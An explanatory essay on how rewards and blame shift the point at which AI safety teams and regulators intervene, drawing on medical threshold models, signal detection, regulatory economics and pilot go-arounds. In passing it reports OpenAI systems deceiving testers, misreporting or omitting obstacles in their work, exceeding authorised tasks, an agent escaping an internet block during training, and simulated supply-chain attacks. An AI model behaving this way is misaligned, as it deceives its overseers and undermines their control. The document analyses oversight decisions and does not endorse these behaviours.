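# How incentives lead AI safety teams and oversight bodies to intervene too often or too rarely

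## What counts as intervening too often or too rarely?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the public bodies that oversee them, must repeatedly decide whether a system is safe enough to train, release or leave in use. An intervention is a decision to delay, restrict, pause, withdraw or forbid a system. Decision-makers can make two kinds of mistake. A needless intervention stops something that would have done no serious harm. A missed intervention is one that would have prevented serious harm but was not made. Pilots can make the same mistakes when deciding whether to abandon a take-off, as can doctors deciding whether to treat a suspected infection and regulators deciding whether to hold back a drug. Much of the theory about these mistakes comes from medicine and psychology.

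Pay, blame and career prospects can push people towards intervening too often or too rarely. To recognise that push, we need to know when a decision-maker without those incentives would intervene, and simply counting mistakes is a poor way to find out.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, took a decision of this kind in September 2026. It had planned to release a system called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the system did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI shelved it. But the system had also become better at finishing hard tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*,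 so users lost something by the decision. "There's a trade-off", as Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, put it. Four outcomes were possible:

| | Release would have led to serious harm | Release would have led to no serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI withholds the system** | Harm prevented | Needless intervention: users go without a useful system |
| **OpenAI releases the system** | Missed intervention: people suffer a harm that withholding would have prevented | Correct release |

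### Who can intervene, and how

Inside a company, the safety team tests systems, writes safety reports or advises on whether to proceed. Executives usually make the decision, and a committee of the board may be able to overrule them. An evaluator independent of the developer can test a system and report its findings, but generally cannot stop the developer's work. A regulator can forbid a release or order a withdrawal where the law gives it that power, and a court can do so once somebody brings a case. Regulators, government institutes, courts and board committees count as oversight bodies if they have the power to examine or stop a company's work.

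Their tools range from mild to drastic. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an episode from the same month, in which an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company ended that training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful systems. A milder option is to release a system with added safeguards. Under a rule described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company requires stronger safeguards once a system can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected targets without a person guiding each step.

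OpenAI uses "threshold" for that level of capability, but what a system can do only partly determines how likely harm is. An intervention threshold is instead the probability of harm above which a decision-maker intervenes.

### Where the threshold should lie

Suppose that a needless intervention costs *C*, a missed one costs *L*, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let *p* be the probability that serious harm follows if nobody intervenes. Intervening is a mistake only if the system was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Proceeding is a mistake only if the system was dangerous, so its expected cost is *pL*. Intervening is the cheaper course when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

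*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Pauker and Kassirer worked out this formula in 1975 for medical treatment under uncertainty. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *C* makes the two expressions identical. The threshold can be almost any probability. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Malaria kills quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy.

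*C* and *L* have to cover everyone affected, including the customers who wait, the company that loses sales, and the strangers whose records leak. Using the decision-maker's private costs instead would give a different threshold. Over-intervention means intervening at a probability below the threshold that the costs to everyone justify, and under-intervention means holding off until the probability is above it.

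Suppose *C* = 1 and *L* = 19, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If twenty systems each carry a 5% risk, stopping them all prevents one serious harm on average and holds up nineteen harmless systems, for a total loss of 19. Releasing them all lets one harm through on average, which is also a loss of 19. So 19 of 20 interventions at the right threshold prove needless, even though the person making them has done nothing wrong. At a 10% risk, nine in ten are still needless, but stopping ten such systems leads to a loss of 9, compared with 19 for releasing them.

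Correct decisions count as zero loss, even though a justified delay also loses sales, because the lost sales are subtracted from the harm of failing to delay. If a delay loses 1 whatever happens and would avert a harm of 20, then failing to delay is a net loss of 19, and the threshold is again 1 in 20.

When the formula gives a threshold that looks too low, the problem may be the value of *C* rather than the formula. In *Rational decision making in medicine*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017) cite an estimate that the benefit of treating suspected tuberculosis is about 36 times the harm. That puts the threshold at 1/37, or 2.7%, and at that probability 36 of every 37 patients treated do not have the disease. They doubt that this can be rational, because it seems to build overtreatment into the theory. But the ratio of 36 counts only illness and death. Adding wasted drugs and clinic time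 to *C* raises the threshold.

A long record of decisions can still help show whether someone intervenes too often or too rarely. Someone who intervenes only when the risk is at least 5% will often be acting on risks well above that, so over many decisions no more than about 95% of the interventions should prove needless. A higher share would suggest intervening too often or overestimating *p*. Likewise, serious harm in more than 5% of releases would suggest intervening too rarely or underestimating *p*. A single disaster would not be enough to suggest either, because a company that releases thirty systems, each with an independent 3% chance of serious harm, meets this standard every time and still has about a 60% chance of at least one serious harm.

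### A bad threshold or a bad test?

Even when their threshold for intervening is in the right place, people can often intervene against safe systems and fail to intervene against dangerous ones, because they cannot tell the two apart. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s and psychologists later adopted, distinguishes this inability from a badly placed threshold.

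Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain the idea with glaucoma, a disease that often comes with high eye pressure. In their illustration, healthy eyes have pressure readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Lowering the cut-off for diagnosis catches more disease but alarms more healthy people, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both mistakes requires a measurement on which healthy and diseased eyes overlap less.

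Evidence about AI systems overlaps in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI system, before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of test runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the system may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. A system that would do serious harm in use could therefore produce such a score, but so could one whose safeguards would have prevented that harm.

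Swets and colleagues also give illustrative figures for breast screening. If doctors act when the probability of cancer is at least 5%, they find 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If they act at 2%, they find 95 and falsely alarm 50. Suppose that tests of AI systems distinguished dangerous systems from harmless ones equally well, that 100 of 2,000 planned releases would do serious harm, and that *C* and *L* are 1 and 19 as before. The last row is for a better test, which identifies 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

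| Policy | Harms prevented | Missed interventions | Needless interventions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene above 5% | 80 | 20 | 380 | 760 |
| Intervene above 2% | 95 | 5 | 950 | 1,045 |
| Better test, intervene above 5% | 90 | 10 | 190 | 380 |

Lowering the threshold prevents 15 more harms but adds 570 needless interventions, a bad trade at these costs. The better test halves both kinds of mistake. Stopping every release would cost 1,900, as would stopping none. Even in the first row, where the threshold is set correctly, 83% of interventions are needless. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that, while the uncertainty stays the same, nobody can reduce misses without raising more false alarms.

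The two faults can also occur separately in the laboratory. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment with three groups. People who received negative feedback raised more false alarms than a control group, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not differ significantly. With about twenty people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in ability, but the shift towards false alarms was large.

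### Why the record misleads

Observers seldom know what *p* was at the time of a decision, but they do know what happened next, and this affects how they judge the decision. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) uses the term for people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to think it was easier to foresee than it seemed at the time. In one of the paper's examples, a patient sues a physician for overlooking a tumour. The early X-ray looks normal to the unaided eye, but an expert who has seen a later one, where the tumour is obvious, testifies that the physician should have spotted it.

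Psychologists test for hindsight bias by giving two groups the same facts and telling only one group the outcome. They ask both groups how likely that outcome was, and ask the informed group to answer as if it did not know. The bias is the gap between the two groups' estimates. It grows when the outcome is easy to explain as a simple chain of causes, and an AI incident report may well describe one, such as a tester noting a warning sign, managers going ahead, and harm following. A release that had a 3% risk of harm and ended badly can then look like a gross failure to intervene.

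Roese and Vohs point out that it is legitimate to learn from an outcome when deciding what to do next. The error is judging the earlier decision by it. An online essay, also called *Hindsight bias*, adds that before the September 11 attacks the American authorities presumably had minor warnings of many other plots as well. Acting on the right warning looks easy afterwards, but catching it would have meant acting on every warning of similar strength, and nobody adds up the effort that would have taken.

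Interventions are often hard to judge afterward because there is no outcome to examine. People can eventually see whether serious harm followed a release, but if OpenAI withholds a system, they can't tell whether that prevented a disaster or delayed a harmless product. A radiologist who suspects cancer can send tissue to a laboratory to learn whether the suspicion was right, but no test can show what a withheld system would have done among millions of users.

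What happened after the GPT-6.1 decision illustrates this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own account, according to which GPT-6.2's reports on its work omit obstacles it met more often than GPT-6 Astra's did. One could argue that OpenAI accepted in November a fault similar to the one it had rejected in September, which would make the delay needless, or equally that the September fault was worse. Even a spotless record for GPT-6.2 would not settle whether the delay was needed, because GPT-6.2 is a different system with tighter restrictions.

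### What the formula leaves out

Stopping and proceeding are rarely the only choices. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with stricter limits on cybersecurity help and, Infobae reports, admitted that these block some legitimate research into software flaws. Such a partial intervention can be justified at a lower risk than a full stop. In the earlier units, a full stop is a loss of 1 and the harm is a loss of 20. If restrictions bring a loss of 0.2 and halve the probability of harm, *p*, the expected loss is 20*p* for an unrestricted release, 0.2 + 10*p* for a restricted one, and 1 for a stop. Restrictions are then justified when *p* is above 2%, and a full stop only when it is above 8%. Without the option of restrictions, a stop would be justified above 5%, so a safeguard with a small downside justifies some intervention at lower risks but makes a full stop harder to justify.

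The formula also assumes that no further information is coming. Pauker and Kassirer allowed for tests by setting two thresholds. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes their rule, under which a doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, investigates between the two, and treats at once above the upper one. Information is worth most when the decision is closest. With *C* = 1 and *L* = 19, a test that settled the matter would be worth up to 0.95 at a 5% risk, nearly as much as avoiding a needless intervention, but only 0.019 at a 0.1% risk. A short delay for more testing can therefore make sense where a permanent ban would not, particularly if the release is hard to undo. For example, a company cannot recall a system that anyone was free to download, though it can switch off one that runs on its own computers.

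People may also disagree about *L*. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that decision-makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal how they weigh benefits against harms, or are unaware of the weights they use. With *C* at 1, an *L* of 19 gives a threshold of 5%, and an *L* of 99 gives 1%. If an executive uses the first value and a regulator uses the second, they can read the same tests, agree that the risk is 3%, and still disagree about the release. The executive would consider it over-intervention to stop the release, while the regulator would consider it under-intervention to allow it. For harms without precedent, there is no record from which to estimate *L*, and people's guesses may differ by far more than a factor of five.

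## How do rewards and blame move the point at which people intervene?

If a missed intervention harms society 19 times as much as a needless one, the right threshold for intervening is a 5% chance that intervention is needed. But the person who decides rarely bears those harms herself. She is more likely to face a poor appraisal, a lost bonus or a hostile hearing, and quite often she faces nothing, because nobody finds out about the mistake. We can find the threshold a purely self-interested person would use by repeating the calculation with these personal consequences instead of the harms to society.

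Suppose that a needless intervention brings her a penalty *a* if somebody notices the mistake, which happens with probability *q*. A missed intervention brings a penalty *m* if somebody traces the harm to her, with probability *r*. Her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*aq* if she intervenes and *pmr* if she proceeds, so she intervenes when

*p* > *aq* / (*aq* + *mr*).

### Two invented cases

Suppose the managers of an employee on a safety team resent needless delays (*a* = 4) and nearly always notice them (*q* = 0.9). The penalty for missing a real danger is two and a half times as large (*m* = 10), but the chance that the miss is traced to her is only 0.2 (*r*), because the harm may surface years later or look like somebody else's fault. Her threshold for intervening is therefore 3.6/(3.6 + 2), or 64%, so she lets through a system with a 50% chance of doing serious harm.

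The public may blame a regulator for disasters, but few people notice when he forbids something harmless (*a* = 2, *q* = 0.1). A disaster would almost certainly lead to an inquiry that names him (*m* = 10, *r* = 0.9), so his threshold is 0.2/(0.2 + 9), or about 2%.

The regulator's intervention point is much closer to 5% than the employee's, and each of his mistakes causes less loss. If he stops a system with a 3% risk, the expected loss to everyone is 0.97 instead of 0.57, so his mistake adds 0.4. If she releases a system with a 50% risk, the expected loss is 9.5 instead of 0.5, so hers adds 9. He would have to make 23 such mistakes to add as much loss as she does with one, although regulators do make a lot of decisions.

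Given these harms to society, the expected penalty for a missed intervention should be 19 times the expected penalty for a needless one, so punishing missed interventions more heavily is not in itself a distortion. Blame is asymmetric when people notice or punish one mistake more than the other, relative to the damage each does. The regulator and the employee both face asymmetric blame, because the ratio is 45 for the regulator and 0.56 for the employee. Doubling every penalty would change neither threshold, because the thresholds depend only on the ratio. Better detection of missed dangers would bring the employee's threshold closer to the right level, but it would still be 26% even if her managers traced every missed danger to her.

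The formula also understates her expected penalty for intervening, because it assumes that managers punish only needless delays, and they often can't tell which delays those are. If they punish all delays equally, intervening brings her a certain penalty of 3.6 and spares her one of at most 2, so she never intervenes, however dangerous the system looks. A bonus for meeting a launch date works the same way, since she loses it whether or not the delay was justified.

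### What future employers will think

Some of the largest penalties are not written in any contract. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) studies managers whose talent nobody knows for sure. Employers infer it from results and base later pay on what they infer. Economists call the effect of these inferences on current decisions "career concerns".

One useful effect is that managers work hard, especially early in their careers, when each result most affects what employers think of them. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it when judging talent, but managers who slackened would look untalented, so they keep working hard.

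Risky decisions are different. In one of Holmström's examples, a manager privately learns a project's chance of success if he is talented. If he is not, it succeeds half the time. The firm gains from any project whose chance is above 50%. Suppose the firm puts the probability that he is talented at 50% and expects him to propose every worthwhile project. By Holmström's formulas, a success then raises that estimate to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 33%. Proposing a project with a 50% chance would lower the estimate to about 47% on average, so he prefers to propose nothing unless the chance is above 75%. Once the firm realises this, it judges failures even more harshly and he raises his threshold again, until he never invests.

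The manager is avoiding the choice that would visibly test his judgement, and that choice varies from job to job. Stopping a release is safer for his reputation if everyone will see what follows a release and nobody can ever learn what a withheld system would have done. But saying nothing is safer in a company where the person who asks for a delay has to defend it alone, while a dozen people share responsibility for the release.

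Holmström also describes what can make people bolder. A manager who knows he is better than employers think may take risks to prove it, and so may one whose pay would rise steeply if he gained a top reputation. He concludes that career motives help or harm depending on how closely the manager's returns match the firm's. On that view, a tester who hopes to join a regulator and one who hopes to run a product team could read the same results and lean in opposite directions on whether to intervene.

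Politicians answer to voters as well as employers. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians try harder to avoid blame than to earn credit. This partly justifies a formula that contains only penalties, since few people thank an official for a disaster that did not happen. Politicians will avoid whichever loss voters would notice and blame on them, so Weaver's argument doesn't favour stopping over proceeding in general. The argument also suggests that politicians will often try to avoid deciding, because handing a hard choice to an agency or a court leaves somebody else to blame. The harm may then arrive before anyone has acted.

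### When superiors wait for complaints

The probabilities *q* and *r* depend a good deal on who complains. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, models an official who grants or refuses a benefit, such as a residence permit or a medical procedure. The official has imperfect evidence about whether the applicant qualifies. The applicant knows, but wants the benefit either way. The official's superiors can find out by investigating, but that is expensive, so they use complaints to decide which cases to investigate. Applicants who qualify complain when the official refuses them, but those who get the benefit without qualifying don't complain.

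Suppose superiors investigate 80% of complaints and 10% of cases without a complaint, and punish wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals equally. Refusing is the intervention here, so the official's private threshold is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. She refuses only when she is at least that sure the applicant does not qualify. With equal penalties and equal scrutiny, the threshold would be 50%. If the applicant is a company that wants permission to sell something, the model predicts under-intervention.

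An organisation that understands how fear of complaints affects its officials will ignore some valid complaints and examine more of the files that nobody has complained about, even though this looks like bad management. If it investigates 50% of complaints and 30% of the quiet cases, the official's threshold for refusing drops to 62.5%. Prendergast also shows that such an organisation takes too long over decisions, because an official who has gathered more evidence is less afraid to refuse. Fear of complaints can therefore make the same office both too slow and too lenient.

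His evidence consists mostly of illustrations. A police officer might let a suspect go rather than risk a complaint of wrongful arrest. A newspaper reported in 2000 that American tax auditors had sharply cut back their investigations after scrutiny of the tax service increased. That report fits the theory, but it can't show whether the dropped investigations were worth making.

The direction of the bias also depends on an assumption about who complains. Neighbours of a chemical plant may complain when an official approves it, in which case approvals would lead to the investigations.

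### Fear of criticism, or favours for industry?

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, compares two explanations for why regulators are lenient with the companies they regulate, using American commissions that set electricity prices. A commission can open a review to cut a company's revenue or do nothing. A review makes sense if the company's costs have fallen and wastes money if they haven't.

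In Leaver's explanation, the commissioners are honest and want to decide well. They differ in how well they read the evidence, and each knows her own ability and wants to look competent to her peers and future employers. The company knows its true costs and can threaten to publicise any mistaken review while keeping quiet when the commission wrongly does nothing.

Suppose able commissioners judge costs correctly 90% of the time and weaker ones 60%, there are equal numbers of each, and all of them follow the evidence. If a commissioner does nothing, an observer puts the chance that she is able at 50%. A justified review raises that to 60%, and a mistaken one lowers it to 20%. On average, an able commissioner who opens a review can expect to be rated at 56%, but a weaker one can expect only 44% and would look better doing nothing. Yet if weaker commissioners never opened reviews, opening one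 would prove ability, and they would want to do it. So when the evidence shows falling costs, they sometimes open a review and sometimes do nothing.

The older explanation is regulatory capture, in which the industry wins over its regulator. Leaver traces the idea to George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that officials in effect sell policies to the highest bidder, and to a formal model that Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published in 1991. In the private formula, the favour that a captured regulator would lose by intervening adds to *a*.

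Capture and Leaver's theory make opposite predictions about what happens when commissioners serve longer terms. Capture predicts fewer reviews, because corrupt understandings need trust, which takes time to build. Leaver's theory predicts more reviews, especially when companies' costs are falling, because commissioners with longer terms worry less about their next job.

Leaver tested this on 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five states changed their commissioners' terms during those years, and the average term there fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. The share of companies facing a new review fell from 63.6% to 4.6% in those states, compared with a fall from 57.1% to 24.5% in states that kept long terms. The gap between the two falls is 26 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 15, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Regressions that control for other features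 of the companies and states also link longer terms to more reviews. Moving from a five-year term to a six-year one was associated with a 6-point rise in the probability of a review on average, a 12-point rise where costs had fallen most, and no rise where costs had grown most. Each extra year was also associated with the average household paying about $20 less a year for electricity.

The records did not always show whether the company or the commission had asked for a review, which makes the test less clear. Longer-serving commissioners may also have held more reviews simply because they had learned how to run them. Leaver replies that reviews dropped straight after states shortened terms, when the commissioners had lost no experience. That seems fair, though it rests on data from eleven states.

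The data are evidence against the version of capture in which regulators become corrupt through long service. Companies have other ways to win regulators over. George Hilton suggested in 1972 that commissioners pacify companies in the hope of a job with them, though Leaver says legislation has since largely prevented this. Capture can also make regulators too strict. Stigler also argued that established firms use regulation to keep competitors out, and a regulator who helped them do this would intervene too often against newcomers.

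These commissioners were setting prices, so a lenient mistake raised bills but did not cause a disaster. A safety regulator also has to fear criticism from victims and journalists. In Leaver's model, if such critics publicise lenient mistakes and ignore harsh ones, weaker regulators become too harsh. If every mistake becomes public, the bias disappears, because neither choice lets a regulator hide a mistake.

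### Why heavy fines can make warnings useless

Many people who spot a danger can only warn somebody with the power to stop it. Blame can also shift their threshold for warning. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) examines the reports that banks send to the authorities about suspicious transfers. American banks can face heavy fines for failing to report a transfer that later proves to be money laundering, but they face none for reporting an honest customer.

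In the model, a bank pays to check each transfer and gets an imperfect indication of whether it is criminal. The bank then decides whether to file a report, but a short report can't convey how strongly the bank suspects the transfer. The authorities decide how hard to investigate based on whether they received a report.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, 10 of which are money laundering. Checking each transfer costs the bank $9 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, so the bank flags 9 of the 10 criminal transfers and 99 of the 990 honest ones. Each report costs $50 to file. If the bank doesn't report a criminal transfer, the authorities have a 5% chance of uncovering it and fining the bank.

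With no fine, the bank saves its $9 and checks nothing. The authorities know only that 1% of transfers are criminal.

Once the fine exceeds $32,000, checking transfers costs the bank less than not checking them. The bank reports the 108 transfers it has flagged, and investigators can now use the reports to decide where to look, because 8.3% of the flagged transfers are criminal, compared with 0.1% of the rest.

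But an unflagged transfer still has a 1 in 892 chance of being criminal. If the fine exceeds $892,000, the expected fine for not reporting one is more than the $50 cost of a report, so the bank reports all 1,000 transfers. A reported transfer then has a 1% chance of being criminal, the same as any transfer had at the start. If the authorities have time to investigate 108 cases, they will find about 1 criminal transfer by choosing reports at random, whereas they would have found 9 if the bank had reported only the flagged transfers. Everyone is worse off than with no fines, because the bank is paying for checks and reports that provide no new information.

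So each bank is too quick to report, and investigators miss crimes as a result. The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more serious, because the authorities then investigate harder, which makes a fine more likely. In the example, if they uncovered 10% of unreported laundering instead of 5%, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $446,000. Cheaper reporting also lowers the fine at which the bank reports everything. At $5 a report, it is $89,200. This may matter for AI incident reports if software can write them. When reporting is too cheap compared with checking, no fine can make the bank check without also making it report everything, so Takáts proposes charging a fee for each report.

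His evidence comes from national trends in the United States. Fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and a wider measure of money-laundering fines had already grown sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering rose until 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level. The agency that receives the reports complained that institutions were filing them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

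Takáts claims only that these trends are consistent with his model, and they could have other explanations. For example, prosecutors may have turned to terrorism after September 2001, although that would not explain a decline that began earlier. Because the crime is hidden, estimates of its volume are also weak evidence that the volume did not change. The agency's complaint is probably the best evidence, since it describes the behaviour itself.

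A later study with better data, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports than they otherwise would have, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is consistent with the model, in which moderate pressure makes reports more informative and only excessive pressure makes them less so. It also shows that a rise in reports is not enough to diagnose crying wolf. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) still call crying wolf a crucial shortcoming that money-laundering controls need to fix.

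### When to expect each bias

The theories don't agree on whether rewards and blame make people intervene more or less often, but they identify features of a job that anyone could check before looking at the record of decisions made in it.

| | Expect under-intervention if | Expect over-intervention if |
|---|---|---|
| **Who loses from a needless stop** | A manager or company that knows it and can retaliate | Scattered people who never learn what they missed |
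| **When harm would appear** | After the decision-maker has moved on | Soon, and in public |
| **Who answers for the harm** | Many people who all approved | One named official |
| **Who answers for a delay** | The person who asked for it | Nobody, because waiting is the default |
| **What critics publicise** | Harsh mistakes | Lenient mistakes |

Some of these have large effects. If the employee in the first example has an even chance of leaving before any harm comes to light, *r* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and her threshold rises from 64% to 78%. If she stays, but ten people approve each release and split the blame, *m* falls from 10 to 1 and her threshold rises to 95%. She would still carry the whole penalty for a delay she alone requested.

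A single decision can have features of both columns. A scandal can also move a job from one column to the other, because journalists and legislators look for other missed dangers for some time afterwards. The prediction is then that behaviour will change, which is easier to test than a claim that someone's threshold is too high or too low.

### Don't people also care about getting it right?

Engineers, inspectors and doctors have professional norms, and many took the job to prevent harm, so one could object that hardly anyone decides by adding up penalties. Leaver cites interviews in which managers in Britain's National Health Service described both a sense of vocation and a strong wish to protect their reputations. One had no intention of "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on".

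The formula can include both motives. Let *w* be the weight that a person gives to the social costs *C* and *L*, next to her own penalties. She then intervenes when

*p* > (*aq* + *wC*) / (*aq* + *mr* + *w*(*C* + *L*)).

If *w* is 1, meaning that each person gives a cost to everyone the same weight as an equal penalty to themselves, the employee's threshold falls from 64% to 18% and the regulator's rises from 2% to 4%. If *w* is 5, the thresholds are 8% and just under 5%. So the objection is strong, because even a moderate amount of sincere concern removes most of the bias in these examples, and what remains affects only the closer decisions. But the employee with a *w* of 1 would still release a system with a 15% risk of serious harm, three times the risk that the social costs justify.

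But norms don't always move people towards the right threshold. They work partly through the opinion of colleagues, which is itself a reward or a penalty, and in Leaver's model the audience that judges a regulator can be her own profession. People will tend to intervene too often if their colleagues excuse false alarms but never missed dangers, and too rarely if their colleagues admire those who get products out on time.

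Sincere concern can also look like fear of blame. Someone who thinks a missed harm would be far worse than others believe will intervene at a lower risk, even if there is no penalty for missing it. People who choose safety work probably worry more about harm than people who choose sales, so a safety team's caution is weak evidence that its incentives are badly set. Better evidence would come from cases where the penalties changed but the people and the dangers stayed the same. The shortened terms of office that Leaver studied come fairly close, although shorter terms may also attract a different sort of commissioner.

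## How often do pilots abort needlessly, and how often do they fail to abort?

Airline pilots can abort a landing or a take-off, and they can be wrong to abort or wrong to continue. These mistakes are easier to count than most, because airlines have written rules for when a crew should abort and onboard recorders log what the aircraft did. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, so if they still fail to abort when they should, fear of blame and hope of promotion can hardly be the whole explanation.

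### Abandoning a landing

In a go-around, the pilots give up on a landing, climb away and usually try again. Most airlines require one when the approach is unstable. An approach is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is, for example, too fast, off its path, sinking too quickly or without its wheels and flaps in position. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), Blajev and Curtis investigated for the Flight Safety Foundation why crews so rarely obey this rule. Earlier studies had found that about 4% of approaches were unstable and that crews went around after only about 3% of those.

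The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022) found the same 3% in newer American data. It matched flight recordings from 2015 to 2018 with reports from controllers and pilots, some of them filed under schemes that offer limited immunity. Crews went around after 16% of the approaches that the team classed as egregiously unstable, so pilots do respond to how bad an approach is, but they still landed from the other 84%. In Britain, the civil aviation regulator's notice *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (CAA, 2026) warns that more crews are continuing unstable approaches, but it gives no rate.

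These percentages depend on what analysts count as unstable. Data4Safety's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) describes a European method with 12 criteria. Between 1,000 and 500 feet, an approach counts as unstable if it fails three of them, while below 500 feet one is enough. One criterion is a descent faster than 1,200 feet a minute for five seconds. When the analysts tried 1,000 feet a minute for three seconds, they got many false alarms. Most airlines require a go-around as soon as a single limit is exceeded, so a crew can break its employer's rule by continuing to land from an approach that is counted as stable in the statistics.

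Breaking the rule also counts as a missed intervention only if it leads to serious harm that a go-around would have prevented, and most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing. The 3% figure shows that pilots go around far less often than their airlines ask, but whether they do so too rarely depends on whether the airlines' rule is roughly right.

### Would more go-arounds be safer?

Going around has its own dangers. Blajev and Curtis reviewed 64 go-arounds from published accident and incident reports and rated 18 as high-risk, 25 as moderate-risk and 21 as no risk. In 34 of the 43 risky ones, the danger came from how the pilots handled the manoeuvre. Pilots had delayed the decision to go around in 39% of the high-risk cases and 8% of the moderate-risk ones. Lack of practice may contribute, since a short-haul pilot goes around once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two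 or three years.

The reviewers did not choose the 64 events at random, so the sample can't show how often go-arounds go wrong. For that, Blajev and Curtis rely on crews' own reports, one in ten of which describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. Applying that figure to a million approaches gives a rough idea of what full obedience to the rule would do:

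| Per million approaches | Today | If every crew obeyed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable approaches | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Go-arounds from them | 1,200 | 40,000 |
| Landings from them | 38,800 | 0 |
| Potentially hazardous go-arounds, at one in ten | 120 | 4,000 |

Full compliance would therefore add about 3,880 potentially hazardous outcomes. This estimate is probably too high, because crews are presumably more likely to report a go-around that goes badly. In recordings of more than 1,500 go-arounds, single-aisle jets exceeded the speed limit for extended flaps in 2.4% of cases and larger jets in 3.4%. At those rates, the extra go-arounds would produce between 930 and 1,320 such events, although other things can also go wrong.

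The sum also leaves out the harm that the extra go-arounds would prevent. According to the CAA, continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. These events are mostly hard landings, landings too far down the runway and tail strikes. The CAA doesn't say what it is comparing unstable approaches with, presumably stable ones, or how common the events are. Suppose they are as bad, on average, as a hazardous go-around. If one go-around in ten is hazardous, the rule breaks even when one unstable landing in ten ends in an adverse event. At 90 times the normal risk, that corresponds to an adverse event in one stable landing in 900. If only 3% of go-arounds are hazardous, the break-even figure is one stable landing in 3,000. If adverse events are rarer than the break-even rate, obeying the rule every time would do more harm than good on this crude measure.

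But the outcomes are unlikely to be equally bad. A few seconds of excess speed may lead only to an inspection, whereas people can die if an aircraft runs off the runway or if the pilots lose control during a go-around. Blajev and Curtis say nobody has yet worked out where the two risks balance.

Full compliance would also change how pilots behave. The recordings show about 2,900 go-arounds per million approaches for all reasons, and full compliance would raise that to 41,700, about 14 times as many. A short-haul pilot would then fly at least one go-around a month and probably get better at it, though controllers would have to find room for the extra traffic. Crews who knew they would have to go around if they were unstable might also take more care to arrive stable, which would reduce the 40,000.

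A rule that picked out the worst approaches would avoid much of this dilemma. If one unstable approach in ten is egregious, crews now land from 84% of the egregious ones, or 3,360 per million approaches. Going around every time would add 336 potentially hazardous outcomes, even at the pessimistic rate of one in ten go-arounds, and would remove the landings most likely to end badly. Blajev and Curtis similarly advise airlines to drop criteria that catch only very low-risk approaches, and to allow for conditions such as a wet runway or a strong tailwind.

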